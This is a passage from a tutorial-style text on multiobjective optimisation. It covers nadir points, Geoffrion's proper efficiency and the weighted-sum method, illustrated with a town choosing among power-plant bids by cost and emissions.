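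A design at 150 million would still look good to an engineer who tried only small changes, since each would make it either more expensive or more polluting. Such an option is *locally efficient*, and a search that proceeds by small steps can get stuck on it. Miettinen proves that in a convex problem every locally efficient option is efficient. Suppose x⁰ dominates x̂, and mix a small share β of x⁰ into x̂. By convexity, every objective at the mixture is at most β times its value at x⁰ plus 1 − β times its value at x̂. The mixture is therefore no worse than x̂ on any objective and better on at least one. Since β can be arbitrarily small, options arbitrarily close to x̂ dominate it, so x̂ is not locally efficient.

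In a discrete problem like the town's, the frontier is a set of separate points, so the ordinary definition of connectedness isn't useful. Researchers instead draw a graph with a node for each efficient option and a link between any two that differ by one elementary swap, and ask whether the graph is connected. For example, suppose a company must link several villages by cable without any loops. Every such network has the same number of cables, and two networks are neighbours if they differ in only one cable. *Biobjective Optimization Problems on Matroids with Binary Costs* (2021) proves that the graph of efficient networks is always connected when there are two objectives and one of them gives each cable a 0 or a 1, for instance according to whether it crosses a nature reserve. In this case every nondominated point is *supported*, meaning that it minimises some weighted sum with positive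 weights, and the graph of supported networks is always connected. If both objectives can take arbitrary values, the graph may be disconnected, and an analyst who moves from neighbour to neighbour can miss part of the frontier.

### The ideal and nadir points

The *ideal point* combines the best feasible value of each objective taken separately. For the town it is (100, 20), which is A's cost and E's emissions. The *nadir point* combines the worst value of each objective among the efficient options only. For the town it is (200, 40), which is E's cost and A's emissions.

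No plant attains the ideal point. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a language-model interface for interactive optimisation, notes that every nondominated point lies in the box between the ideal and nadir points. The box can also contain dominated points, such as F's.

Some problems have efficient options but no ideal point. If x can be any number and the objectives are x and −x, every option is efficient, but neither objective has a lowest value.

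Emmerich and Deutz also define a *maximal point*, which gives the worst value of each objective among all feasible options. For the town it is (200, 44), because G counts even though it is dominated.

### Normalised scores

Analysts often use the ideal and nadir points to put the objectives on a common scale. The *normalised* score of an option on objective i is

(fᵢ(x) − idealᵢ) / (nadirᵢ − idealᵢ),

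which is 0 at the ideal value and 1 at the nadir value. For plant B, the cost score is (110 − 100)/100 = 0.10 and the emissions score is (32 − 20)/20 = 0.60.

| Plant | Normalised cost | Normalised emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| E | 1 | 0 |
| F (dominated) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| G (dominated) | 0 | 1.20 |

Normalising doesn't change which plants dominate which. It also makes the units irrelevant, so the council gets the same scores whether it records emissions in kilotonnes or tonnes. If an objective's ideal and nadir values are equal, the formula would divide by zero, but all the efficient options then tie on that objective, so the analyst can leave it out.

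The common scale still contains an exchange rate. One normalised unit is 100 million euros on one objective and 20 kilotonnes on the other, so someone who adds the two scores is valuing a kilotonne at 5 million euros. That rate comes from the range of bids, and nobody on the council chose it. If E withdrew, the ideal point would be (100, 29) and the nadir point (145, 40), and the rate would drop to about 4.1 million. (The nearest option to the ideal point can change with the nadir point for the same reason.)

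Using the maximal point instead of the nadir point makes this problem worse, because even a dominated plant can then change the scale. Suppose someone proposes a plant that costs 210 million euros and emits 120 kilotonnes, which every other plant dominates. The nadir point doesn't change, and B still has the lowest total score, at 0.70. With the maximal point, the ranges become 110 million euros and 100 kilotonnes, a kilotonne is worth only 1.1 million euros, and A has the lowest score, at 0.20 against B's 0.21.

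### Why the nadir point is hard to find

Finding the ideal point takes one single-objective optimisation for each objective. The usual estimate of the nadir point reuses those results in a *payoff table*. The analyst minimises each objective in turn and writes the full objective vector of each solution in its own row. The ideal values are on the diagonal, and the highest number in each column estimates the nadir value for that objective. The town's table has two rows, (100, 40) for A and (200, 20) for E, so the estimate is (200, 40), which is the true nadir point.

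The table gives the correct value, 40, only because the computer returned A as the cheapest plant. G costs the same, and if the computer had returned G, the rows would be (100, 44) and (200, 20), and the table would give 44. The analyst can prevent this error by choosing the cleanest of the cheapest plants and the cheapest of the cleanest ones.

With two objectives, this correction always gives the exact nadir point if both optimisations have a solution. Any plant that emits more than A also costs at least as much, so A dominates it. No efficient plant can therefore emit more than A, and by the same argument none can cost more than E. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) includes this result for two-objective problems in general.

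With three objectives, the table can be wrong even without ties. Consider four options with the scores

(0, 4, 4), (4, 0, 4), (4, 4, 0) and (6, 1, 1).

All four are efficient. Each of the first three is the only best option on one objective, so the payoff table consists of those three rows and the nadir estimate from it is (4, 4, 4). The true nadir point is (6, 4, 4), because (6, 1, 1) is efficient and scores 6 on the first objective. That option is not in the table because it is not the best on any objective. If its first score were 600, it would still be efficient and the estimate for that objective would still be 4.

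Miettinen cites examples of such errors that Weistroffer published in 1985. Reeves and Reid proposed in 1988 to raise the estimates by a small tolerance. Miettinen calls this ad hoc, and the example with 600 shows that no fixed tolerance is always enough. Isermann and Steuer also published three exact methods for linear problems in 1988, but all three needed a lot of computation. When Miettinen was writing in 1994, there was no constructive method for nonlinear problems.

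### Computing the nadir point exactly

If the analyst has computed the whole frontier, each objective's nadir value is the highest number in its column. Otherwise, the analyst has to maximise each objective over the efficient set, which is usually not convex and has no simple description as a list of constraints. *Effective anytime algorithm for multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems* (2024) describes this as very difficult in general. In *Nadir Values*, Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000) give a method for three objectives.

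To narrow the search for the nadir value of objective i, the analyst can ignore objective i, find the options that are efficient on the remaining objectives, and take the highest value of objective i among them. If several options tie on all the remaining objectives, only the one with the lowest value of objective i counts. For the four options above, ignoring the first objective leaves the pairs (4, 4), (0, 4), (4, 0) and (1, 1). The last three are efficient, and their first scores are 4, 4 and 6, so the nadir value is 6.

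To see why this works when Y is compact, suppose an efficient option x has the nadir value of objective i but is not efficient on the remaining objectives. Then some option x′ that is efficient on those objectives dominates x there. After breaking ties as above, x′ is also efficient on the full list. Since x is efficient, x′ cannot dominate it on the full list, so x′ must have a higher value of objective i. This contradicts x having the highest value of objective i among efficient options.

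With two objectives, the method reduces to the corrected payoff table. With p objectives, the analyst needs a frontier for p − 1 of them, which in a continuous problem usually has p − 2 dimensions. *Computing the nadir point for multiobjective discrete optimization problems* (Kirlik and Sayın, 2015) presents an algorithm that exhaustively searches a space of p − 2 dimensions for each nadir value. This space is a line with three objectives and has four dimensions with six.

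Other exact algorithms find nadir points for integer programs, in which the decision variables are whole numbers. Koksalan and Lokman (2015), in *Finding nadir points in multi-objective integer programs*, give one for problems whose data are also whole numbers, and note that finding the nadir point is especially hard with more than three objectives. Özpeynirci (2017), in *On Nadir Points of Multiobjective Integer Programming Problems*, proves properties that limit where the nondominated points that determine the nadir can lie, which reduces the space the algorithm has to search.

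## Proper efficiency: ruling out unbounded trade-offs

Some points on a frontier are poor choices because a tiny loss on one objective would bring a much larger gain on another. The *trade-off* of a move is the gain divided by the loss. An efficient option is *properly efficient* if the trade-offs available from it have a finite bound, and *improperly efficient* otherwise.

### A point that few people would choose

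Suppose the feasible objective vectors fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 1), and lower scores are better on both objectives. The frontier is the lower left quarter of the circle, which runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Its points are

(1 − cos θ, 1 − sin θ),

where θ is the angle from (0, 1) in radians, between 0 and π/2.

The point (0, 1) is efficient, because every other point in the disc has a higher first score. But moving along the edge by an angle of 0.1 radians raises the first score by only about 0.005 and lowers the second by about 0.1, a gain of about 20 units for each unit lost. An angle of 0.01 gives a gain of about 200 per unit. For a small angle θ the ratio is close to 2/θ, so it grows without limit as θ approaches 0.

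Suppose a decision-maker values one unit of the second objective at v units of the first. A small move θ away from (0, 1) worsens the first objective by about θ²/2 and improves the second by about θ, which is worth vθ. The move is therefore worthwhile whenever θ is less than about 2v. Even if v is only 0.001, the gain from a move of 0.001 is about twice the loss. Stopping at (0, 1) makes sense only for someone who would accept no loss on the first objective for any gain on the second. The few people with such priorities don't need a frontier, because they can minimise the first objective and use the second to break ties.

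### Geoffrion's definition

The standard definition comes from Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a RAND Corporation memorandum for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 1968. Geoffrion maximises. For minimisation, a feasible option x° is properly efficient if it is efficient and there is a number M > 0 with the following property. For every objective i and every feasible x with fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(x°), there is some objective j with fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(x°) and

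(fᵢ(x°) − fᵢ(x)) / (fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x°)) ≤ M.

The numerator is the gain in one objective and the denominator is the loss in another. For a given x°, the same M must work for every objective and every alternative, but M can differ between choices of x°. At angle θ on the disc, the smallest M that works is the larger of tan θ and 1/tan θ. This is 1 in the middle of the arc, about 10 at 0.1 radians and about 100 at 0.01 radians. No M works at the two ends of the arc, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the only improper points.

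The words "some objective j" matter when there are three or more objectives. Suppose the town's council adds noise to its list. Compared with the plant it prefers, another plant emits 5 kilotonnes less, costs 20 million euros more and is 0.001 decibels louder. The gain is 5,000 kilotonnes per decibel, which looks like a very good trade, but only 0.25 kilotonnes per million euros, which the council may reasonably reject. One substantial loss is enough to explain the council's choice, and the objective on which that loss occurs can differ from one alternative to the next.

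An option is improper only if the gain on some objective can be arbitrarily large compared with every loss at once. Geoffrion argues that if x° is improper, then for each M some alternative gains more than M times as much on one objective as it loses on any other. Because there are finitely many objectives, the same one must come up infinitely often as M runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. Geoffrion concludes that x° "certainly seems undesirable", as long as the decision-maker still wants more of that objective.

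This argument works only for finitely many objectives. Engau (2015), in *Definition and characterization of Geoffrion proper efficiency for real vector optimization*, gives counterexamples to the usual theorems about proper solutions when there are infinitely many objectives, and restores the theorems by slightly changing the definition.

Geoffrion's condition limits the gains that the decision-maker passes up, so alternatives with huge losses and small gains are harmless. *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions* (2026) instead describes it as a limit on how much the other objectives can deteriorate. The paper also fixes j before x, which changes the result. If an analyst lists the disc's second objective twice, (0, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1), and no point improves one copy and worsens the other. If the analyst may pick the copy as j in advance, there is nothing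 to check and the improper point passes. In Geoffrion's order, j is chosen after x and must be an objective that gets worse. Only the first objective does, and the trade-off is unbounded as before.

### Kuhn and Tucker's earlier test

Kuhn and Tucker's 1951 version of properness uses derivatives. An efficient solution is proper in this sense if no direction of movement improves one objective at first order (at a nonzero initial rate) without also, at first order, worsening another objective or violating a constraint that holds with equality. The point (0, 1) fails because moving straight down from it improves the second score at first order, leaves the first unchanged, and departs from the circle only at second order.

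Geoffrion shows with one example that Kuhn and Tucker's test is too lenient. When maximising x² and −x³ for x ≥ 0, the solution x = 0 is efficient, because any positive x lowers the second objective. It also passes the test, because both derivatives are zero there and no direction brings a first-order gain. But moving to x = 0.1 gains 0.01 on the first objective and loses 0.001 on the second, and moving to x = 0.01 gains 0.0001 and loses 0.000001. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/x, which grows without bound as x approaches 0, so the solution is improper under Geoffrion's definition. Kuhn and Tucker's test detects first-order gains with only second-order losses, as on the disc, but not second-order gains with third-order losses.

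For differentiable functions, and under a technical condition on the constraints, every solution that is proper in Geoffrion's sense also passes Kuhn and Tucker's test. If the functions are also concave (for maximisation), the two notions are equivalent. Geoffrion's definition also needs no derivatives, so it applies to a list of seven plants.

### Definitions that use cones

Geoffrion's ratios compare one objective with another, so they fit ordinary dominance but not the wider domination cones that express partial preferences. Several mathematicians therefore restated proper efficiency geometrically. Liu and Song (2001) compare about a dozen versions in *On Proper Efficiencies in Locally Convex Spaces*, and the most useful here are Borwein's, Benson's and Henig's.

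An arrow from a nondominated point to another feasible point never points in an improving direction, meaning one that lowers some score and raises none, because the other point would then dominate the first. But the directions of a sequence of such arrows can converge to an improving one. On the disc, the arrows from (0, 1) to ever closer points on the arc become steeper, and their directions converge to (0, −1), which is an improving direction.

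In Borwein's definition (1977), a point is proper if no improving direction is the limit of arrows to feasible points that close in on it. Benson (1979), in *An improved definition of proper efficiency for vector maximization*, considers arrows to all feasible points, near and far. (Both first add to the feasible set every vector that a feasible one dominates.)

An example from Weidner (2017), *Proper Efficiency and Cone Efficiency*, shows the difference. The frontier consists of the points (−t, −1/t) for every positive t. Near (−1, −1) the curve slopes at 45 degrees, so small moves have trade-offs close to 1 and the point is proper in Borwein's sense. But moving from there to (−100, −0.01) gains 99 units on the first objective and loses 0.99 on the second, a ratio of 100. Moving to (−t, −1/t) gives a ratio of t, which has no upper limit, so the point is improper in Geoffrion's sense. It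 is also improper in Benson's sense, because the directions from (−1, −1) to distant points approach (−1, 0). Every point on the curve is improper in both of these senses.

Benson proved that his definition agrees with Geoffrion's under ordinary dominance. According to Liu and Song, every point that is proper in Benson's sense is also proper in Borwein's. Benson's and Borwein's definitions coincide if the feasible objective vectors, together with everything they dominate, form a set whose closure is convex.

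In Henig's definition (1982), a point is proper if it is still nondominated under some wider convex cone whose interior contains every nonzero vector with no negative entries. This definition also agrees with Geoffrion's under ordinary dominance. With two objectives, a plant is properly efficient if there is some price range, starting above zero and ending below infinity, over which no other plant dominates it. The range can be as wide as needed and can differ from plant to plant. Plant D is nondominated only if the range extends above 15 million euros per kilotonne, and A only if it starts below 1.25 million.

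### How much the definition excludes

In convex problems, excluding the improper solutions loses almost nothing. Geoffrion used a 1953 theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell to show that if the feasible set is closed and convex and the objectives are continuous and concave (for maximisation), the objective vector of every improper solution is a limit of objective vectors of proper ones. On the disc, the points at angles 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are all proper, and they approach the improper point (0, 1).

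When the set Y of feasible objective vectors is convex and compact, a proof can use a two-player game. Let y° be a nondominated point.

1. One player picks a point y in Y. The opponent picks positive weights λ that add up to 1, each at least 1/n. The first player then pays the opponent the weighted sum of the differences, λ·(y − y°).
2. The payment is linear in each player's choice, and both sets of choices are convex and compact. By the minimax theorem, there is a pair (yₙ, λₙ) at which neither player can do better by changing their own choice.
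3. The first player could have picked y° and paid nothing, so the payment at this pair is at most zero. Since the opponent cannot raise it, λ·(yₙ − y°) ≤ 0 for all the weights allowed.
4. The point yₙ minimises a weighted sum with positive weights, and Geoffrion proved that every such point is proper.
5. As n grows, some of the points yₙ converge to a limit in Y. Its weighted sum is no higher than that of y° for any positive weights, so it is no worse than y° on any objective. Nothing dominates y°, so the limit is y° itself.

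Weidner, building on Henig, states that even without convexity, the proper points come arbitrarily close to every nondominated point if Y is closed and at least one proper point exists. In a nonconvex example from Liu and Song, shifted here so that no score is negative, the frontier consists of two quarter circles, one from (0, 2) to (1, 1) and the other from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Both ends are improper, and so is (1, 1), where the frontier flattens out and then drops vertically. Every other point is proper.

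The definition sometimes excludes every efficient option, as on Weidner's curve. *Proper Efficiency in Linear Fractional Vector Optimization via Benson's Characterization* (Huong, Wen and colleagues, 2021) includes an example with options (x₁, x₂), where both numbers are nonnegative, and objectives −x₂ and x₂/(x₁ + x₂ + 1), both minimised. The efficient options are those with x₂ = 0, which all score (0, 0). Moving to x₂ = 1 gains one unit on the first objective and loses 1/(x₁ + 2) on the second, a loss that approaches zero as x₁ grows. This can happen only because x₁ is unbounded. Choo proved that when the objectives are ratios of linear functions and the feasible set is bounded, every efficient solution is proper.

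More often, the definition excludes no efficient solutions. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* proves that every efficient solution of a linear problem is proper. This follows from Benson's definition. The feasible objective vectors of a linear problem form a shape with finitely many flat sides, so the directions of the arrows from any of its points already include all their limits. If one of those limits were an improving direction, it would be the direction of an actual arrow, and the point would be dominated.

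Every efficient option in a finite list is also properly efficient. Any alternative that is better on one objective must be worse on another, or it would dominate the option. A finite list gives finitely many ratios of gain to loss, so the largest can serve as M. Plants A to E are therefore all properly efficient, and the definition does not help the council choose among them.

Proper efficiency does not help with every anomaly either. In the earlier case, the council could build either A or, for 110 million euros, a plant with any positive level of emissions. A is the only efficient option there, and it is also properly efficient with M = 4, because no alternative saves more than 40 kilotonnes for the extra 10 million euros.

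Properness also depends on how the analyst measures the objectives. Consider an investor who divides money between a safe account and a risky fund, and wants a high expected return and low risk. Putting a share s into the fund raises the return in proportion to s and the variance in proportion to s². If the investor measures risk by variance, the return gained per unit of added risk is proportional to 1/s, which is unbounded near s = 0, so keeping everything in the safe account is improper. If the investor measures risk by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, this ratio is constant and the same choice is proper. Dominance is the same under both measures. *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization* (Zamani and Soleimani-damaneh, 2019) gives this example in abstract form, along with conditions under which rescaling preserves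 properness. In the simplest case, the scores are bounded and the rescaling function is smooth, with a positive slope everywhere, including at the ends of the range. Each ratio then changes by at most a fixed factor. Normalising the objectives meets this condition, but taking the square root does not, because its slope is infinite at zero.

### A bound fixed in advance

Wierzbicki objects that the definition is too weak for applications, because "bounded" only means smaller than infinity. On the disc, the point at an angle of 0.000001 has practically the same scores as (0, 1) and is proper, although a decision-maker there could gain nearly a million units on one criterion for each unit lost on the other. We can do without the improper points because proper points come so close to them, but this also means that excluding them achieves little.

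Wierzbicki's remedy is to choose the bound M beforehand and keep only the options whose trade-offs stay within it. With M = 10, the disc's frontier loses about 6 degrees at each end of its 90. The remaining point nearest to (0, 1) is about (0.005, 0.9), and moving there from (0, 1) worsens the first objective by 0.005 and improves the second by 0.1. Wierzbicki writes M as 1 + 1/ε and shows that this rule amounts to dominance under a slightly wider cone, whose extra width depends on ε. The ordinary properly efficient set is the union of the sets this rule gives for all positive ε. A computer can enforce the bound during the search by using a function from reference point methods.

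Kesarwani, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions*, also work with a preset bound, since under Geoffrion's definition the bound is unknown beforehand and varies from solution to solution. A preset bound matters for computation because algorithms return approximate solutions. *On a Practical Notion of Geoffrion Proper Optimality in Multicriteria Optimization* shows that approximately proper solutions can converge to a solution with unbounded trade-offs, and that a restricted definition reduces this problem. On the disc, an algorithm could return proper points at angles of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, converging to (0, 1). With a fixed M, it would have to stop before reaching that point.

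Unlike the original definition, a fixed bound can exclude plants from the town's list. The table gives the smallest M that works for each efficient plant.

| Plant | Smallest M, in million euros and kilotonnes | Smallest M, in normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| C | 10 | 2 |
| D | 15 | 3 |
| E | 7.5 | 1.5 |

For example, moving from D to C saves 15 million euros and adds 1 kilotonne, which is the best trade-off available from D. In normalised scores, the same move gains 0.15 and loses 0.05.

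Under Geoffrion's definition a change of units only changes M, but once the council has fixed M, the units affect which plants survive. With a bound of 5 in the original units, the council keeps A and B, whereas with a bound of 2.5 in normalised scores, it keeps B, C and E. Wierzbicki therefore assumes at first that the objectives have no units and can be compared directly.

Wierzbicki also thinks a bound of 1 or less makes no sense. On a smooth frontier with two objectives, the trade-offs for small moves in opposite directions are reciprocals, so one of them is always at least 1. B's figure in normalised scores is below 1 only because the list has gaps.

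Braun and Shukla (2024), in *On cone-based decompositions of proper Pareto-optimality in multi-objective optimization*, interpret a strict bound M as the number of units of one objective that the decision-maker would trade for a unit of another. With two objectives and M above 1, the bound has the same effect, apart from ties, as a price range from 1/M to M. The bound of 5 corresponds to a price between 0.2 and 5 million euros per kilotonne, and the normalised bound of 2.5 corresponds to a price between 2 and 12.5 million. The council's choice of M therefore expresses a preference, which it has to be as willing to defend as it would be to defend the prices.

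An analyst can also report the bound for each option and let the decision-maker choose which to exclude. *Towards multiobjective optimization and control of smart grids* (2019) does this for electricity networks, where the bound at a chosen efficient point shows the decision-maker how much a small concession on one objective could improve another. The study has no formula for the frontier, so it calculates the trade-offs between the chosen point and the solutions for 22 other settings of a parameter, and takes the largest. The sample can miss the largest trade-off on the frontier, so the estimated bound may be too low but never too high.

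## Weighted sums of the objectives

One way to guarantee a bound on trade-offs is to add the objectives together. In the *weighted sum method*, the analyst multiplies each objective by a weight λᵢ and picks the feasible option with the lowest total,

λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + … + λₚfₚ(x).

The weighted sum is the simplest *scalarisation*, a method that replaces the several objectives with one function or one constrained problem that has a single answer. It is also the most widely used, according to Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the order of the solutions unchanged. Many textbooks therefore make the weights add up to 1.

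### Positive weights give bounded trade-offs

Geoffrion proved two theorems, stated here for minimisation, that connect weighted sums with proper efficiency. A solution is properly efficient if it is efficient and there is a finite bound M on the gain available per unit lost.

**Theorem 1.** If x° minimises a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights, then x° is properly efficient, and M = (p − 1) × (the largest ratio of two weights) can serve as the bound in the definition of proper efficiency.

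An option that dominated x° would have a lower total, so x° is efficient. To prove the bound, suppose some option x violates it.

1. Then x is better than x° on some objective i, and its gain there is more than M times its loss on every objective that gets worse.
2. Since M is at least (p − 1)λⱼ/λᵢ, the gain on i is more than (p − 1)λⱼ/λᵢ times the loss on each such objective j. The same inequality holds if objective j does not get worse, because its "loss" is then zero or negative.
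3. Multiply each inequality by λᵢ/(p − 1) and add up all p − 1 of them. The result is that λᵢ times the gain on i is greater than the sum of λⱼ times the loss on j, over all the other objectives.
4. The total for x is therefore lower than the total for x°, which is impossible.

For example, a council that minimises cost plus 5 times emissions chooses plant B, and the theorem gives M = 5. The smallest bound that works for B is 1.25, so the theorem's bound can be larger than necessary. On the disc of radius 1, the point at angle θ minimises the weighted sum with weights cos θ and sin θ, and there the theorem gives the smallest M that works.

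The factor p − 1 is necessary because small losses on many objectives can add up. With ten equally weighted objectives, an alternative that improves one by 8.9 units and worsens each of the other nine by 1 unit has a higher total than x°. So x° can still be the minimiser even though the alternative offers a trade-off of 8.9.

### The converse needs convexity

**Theorem 2.** In a convex problem, every properly efficient option minimises some weighted sum with positive weights.

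Suppose x° is properly efficient with bound M. The proof builds the weights in four steps.

1. Fix an objective i. No feasible x can satisfy both fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(x°) and, for every other objective j, fᵢ(x) + M·fⱼ(x) < fᵢ(x°) + M·fⱼ(x°). Such an x would improve objective i by more than M times its loss on every other objective.
2. If several convex functions are never all negative at the same point of a convex set, then some weighted average of them is never negative there. Apply this to the p differences in step 1. It gives nonnegative numbers μⱼ, which depend on i and add up to at most 1, such that fᵢ(x) + M·Σμⱼfⱼ(x) is never lower than its value at x°. The sum runs over the objectives other than i.
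3. Do the same for every objective i and add up the p results.
4. In the total, each objective has a coefficient of 1 plus something nonnegative. These coefficients are positive weights, and x° minimises the weighted sum that they define.

Only step 2 uses convexity. In a convex problem, an analyst who tries all positive weights therefore finds exactly the properly efficient options. In other problems the method still returns only properly efficient options, but it can miss some of them.

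### What happens when a weight is zero

If the council puts no weight on emissions, A and G tie, so the method may return G, which is only weakly efficient. When some weights are zero but at least one is positive, every minimiser is still weakly efficient, because an option that was better on every objective would have a lower total. A unique minimiser is efficient, but it may be improperly efficient, like the point (0, 1) on the disc.

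Any positive weight on emissions breaks the tie in favour of A. The analyst can also minimise the objectives in order of priority, using each one only to separate options that tie on all the earlier ones. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that this method always leads to a nondominated corner of the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the feasible objective vectors.

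### Weights as prices

With two objectives, the council can divide the total by the weight on cost and minimise

cost + t × emissions,

where t is a price in millions of euros per kilotonne. As with the price ranges earlier, B is the choice between 1.25 and 7.5. The council gets A below 1.25 and E above 7.5.

Minimising the total never selects C or D, whatever the price t. C has a lower total than B only if t is above 10, and a lower total than E only if t is below 7, which can't both be true. D would need a price both above about 11.7 and below about 6.1. C comes closest to being selected at t = 7.5, where its total is 355 million, 5 million more than B and E.

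The plot of the plants shows the reason. All points with the same total lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and the price determines the slope. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter, describes the method as choosing a slope and then pushing the line down and to the left as far as possible while it still touches the frontier. A string pulled tight around the seven dots would trace the edge of their convex hull. Its lower left side would run straight from A to B and from B to E, with C and D inside the string, slightly above the stretch from B to E. Whatever its slope, a line moving down and to the left passes C and D before it passes the last of A, B and E.

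A, B and E are the *supported* plants, meaning that each minimises some weighted sum with positive weights. C and D are efficient but *unsupported*. Definitions of "supported" differ. Bachtler, for instance, allows zero weights, which would make the point (0, 1) on the disc supported. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes that the usual definitions agree for combinatorial problems with two objectives.

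Rejecting C is right if the town is one of many. Suppose nine identical towns each need a plant. Nine plants of type C cost 1,170 million euros and emit 270 kilotonnes a year. Seven of type B and two of type E cost the same and emit 264 kilotonnes a year. A single town cannot build seven ninths of B and two ninths of E, so this argument does not apply to it. If it has to cut emissions to 30 kilotonnes a year, C is the cheapest way to do so, but a council that relied on weighted sums would never find it.

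Whether a plant is supported depends on the other bids. If E withdrew, the string would run from A through B and C to D, and the council would get C at prices between 10 and 15 million and D at prices above 15 million.

On a frontier that bulges towards the upper right, only the ends are supported. Emmerich and Deutz warn that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions on such frontiers. For example, the frontier could be the quarter circle y₁² + y₂² = 1 with neither score negative. The scores add up to 1.41 at the balanced point (0.71, 0.71), but to 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). As the weights change, the choice stays at one end until the weights are equal, then jumps to the other. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of unsupported points in combinatorial problems may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

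### Equal weights and the choice of units

A council that wants to be neutral may give both objectives the same weight. The rate at which this trades one objective for the other depends on how the council records the scores.

| Scores that the council adds | Implied price (million euros per kilotonne) | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in millions, emissions in kilotonnes | 1 | A |
| Cost in billions, emissions in kilotonnes | 1,000 | E |
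| Normalised scores | 5 | B |
| Normalised scores after E withdraws | 4.1 | B |

With normalised scores, E's withdrawal lowers the implied price, but B still wins because it is the best choice over a wide range of prices. If the council instead gives normalised emissions a weight of 22 per cent and normalised cost 78 per cent, the implied price with all the bids is 1.41 million euros per kilotonne, and B's score of 0.210 beats A's 0.220. If E withdraws, the same weights imply a price of 1.15 million, and A's score of 0.220 beats B's 0.233. The council would switch from B to A because of the withdrawal of E, which it was not going to build.

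A council can avoid this by setting the price directly. At 1.41 million euros per kilotonne, it would choose B whether or not E is available.

### Why weights do not measure importance

The manual for MATLAB's *Optimization Toolbox* (2005) warns that weights do not necessarily correspond to the relative importance of the objectives, though people often read them that way. Suppose all the councillors agree that emissions are three times as important as cost. With cost in millions and emissions in kilotonnes, weights of 1 and 3 give B. With normalised scores, the same weights imply a price of 15 million and give E. The councillors' agreement does not settle which is right, because it does not specify how many euros to give up for how many kilotonnes.

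The effect of changing a weight also need not be proportional to the change. B stays the best plant as the council raises its price from 1.3 to 7.4 million, but a further rise to 7.6 million changes the choice to E, which emits 12 kilotonnes less and costs 90 million more.

The result also depends on how the objectives are listed. Suppose the consultants split emissions into carbon dioxide and soot, and every plant produces the two in the same proportion. Giving the three normalised objectives equal weights then counts emissions twice. This doubles the implied price from 5 to 10 million and changes the best plant from B to E, even though nobody values clean air more than before.

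The weight on a normalised objective is the value of moving that objective from its nadir to its ideal value. Equal weights mean that the council would pay at most 100 million euros to cut emissions from 40 to 20 kilotonnes. Analysts usually elicit weights by asking about changes of this kind.

Even with well-chosen weights, a weighted sum trades one objective for another at a constant rate, so enough savings can compensate for any amount of pollution. Scott and Antonsson's *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* treats the degree of compensation between objectives separately from their weights and replaces the weighted sum with a larger family of formulas.

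### Even weights give uneven points

If the council has not settled on a price, the analyst can vary the weights, solve the problem each time and show the council the results. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why this method reaches all parts of the frontier only when the frontier is convex. They also point out that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced points, even on a convex frontier.

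For example, on the frontier y₁·y₂ = 1, we can minimise w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂ by substituting y₂ = 1/y₁ and setting the derivative to zero, which gives y₁ = √((1 − w)/w).

| Weight w | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 3 | 1.53 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| y₂ | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.53 | 3 |

The two outer gaps are about 1.5 units long and the two inner gaps about 0.6. The weights determine the slope at which the line touches the curve. The curve bends sharply near (1, 1), so a large change in slope moves the point only a little. Further out the curve is nearly straight, so a small change in slope moves the point a long way. On a completely straight stretch, the point jumps from one end to the other as the slope passes a single value. This is why varying the weights in a linear problem usually produces only the corners of the frontier, even though every efficient solution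 is supported.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by using the speed at which a point moves along the frontier as the weight changes. Adding up this speed gives the fraction of the frontier's length covered at each weight. The analyst then inverts this relation to find the weights at which the fraction is 0, 1/4, 1/2 and so on. For the stretch of y₁·y₂ = 1 in the table, the weights for five evenly spaced points are about 0.1, 0.21, 0.5, 0.79 and 0.9.

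The speed is usually unknown beforehand, so SURF starts with some weights, solves the problem for each, estimates the speed from the distances between neighbouring solutions, and repeats with better weights. For two objectives and under regularity conditions, the error falls quickly to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of points. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends the idea to more objectives, replacing lengths with areas, and lets the user ask for more points in some regions than in others. With p objectives, the floor is proportional to N to the power −2/(p − 1), so halving it takes twice as many points with three objectives and four times as many with five.

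Both methods measure distance in the objective space, so whether points are evenly spaced depends on the units. An analyst who records emissions in tonnes will get points spaced almost entirely by emissions, and should normalise the scores first.

### Which weights to try

For a short list of plants, the main problem is wasted work rather than uneven spacing. With normalised scores, the council gets A when the weight on emissions is below 0.2, B between 0.2 and 0.6, and E above 0.6. An analyst who tries the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 therefore solves eleven problems to find three plants.

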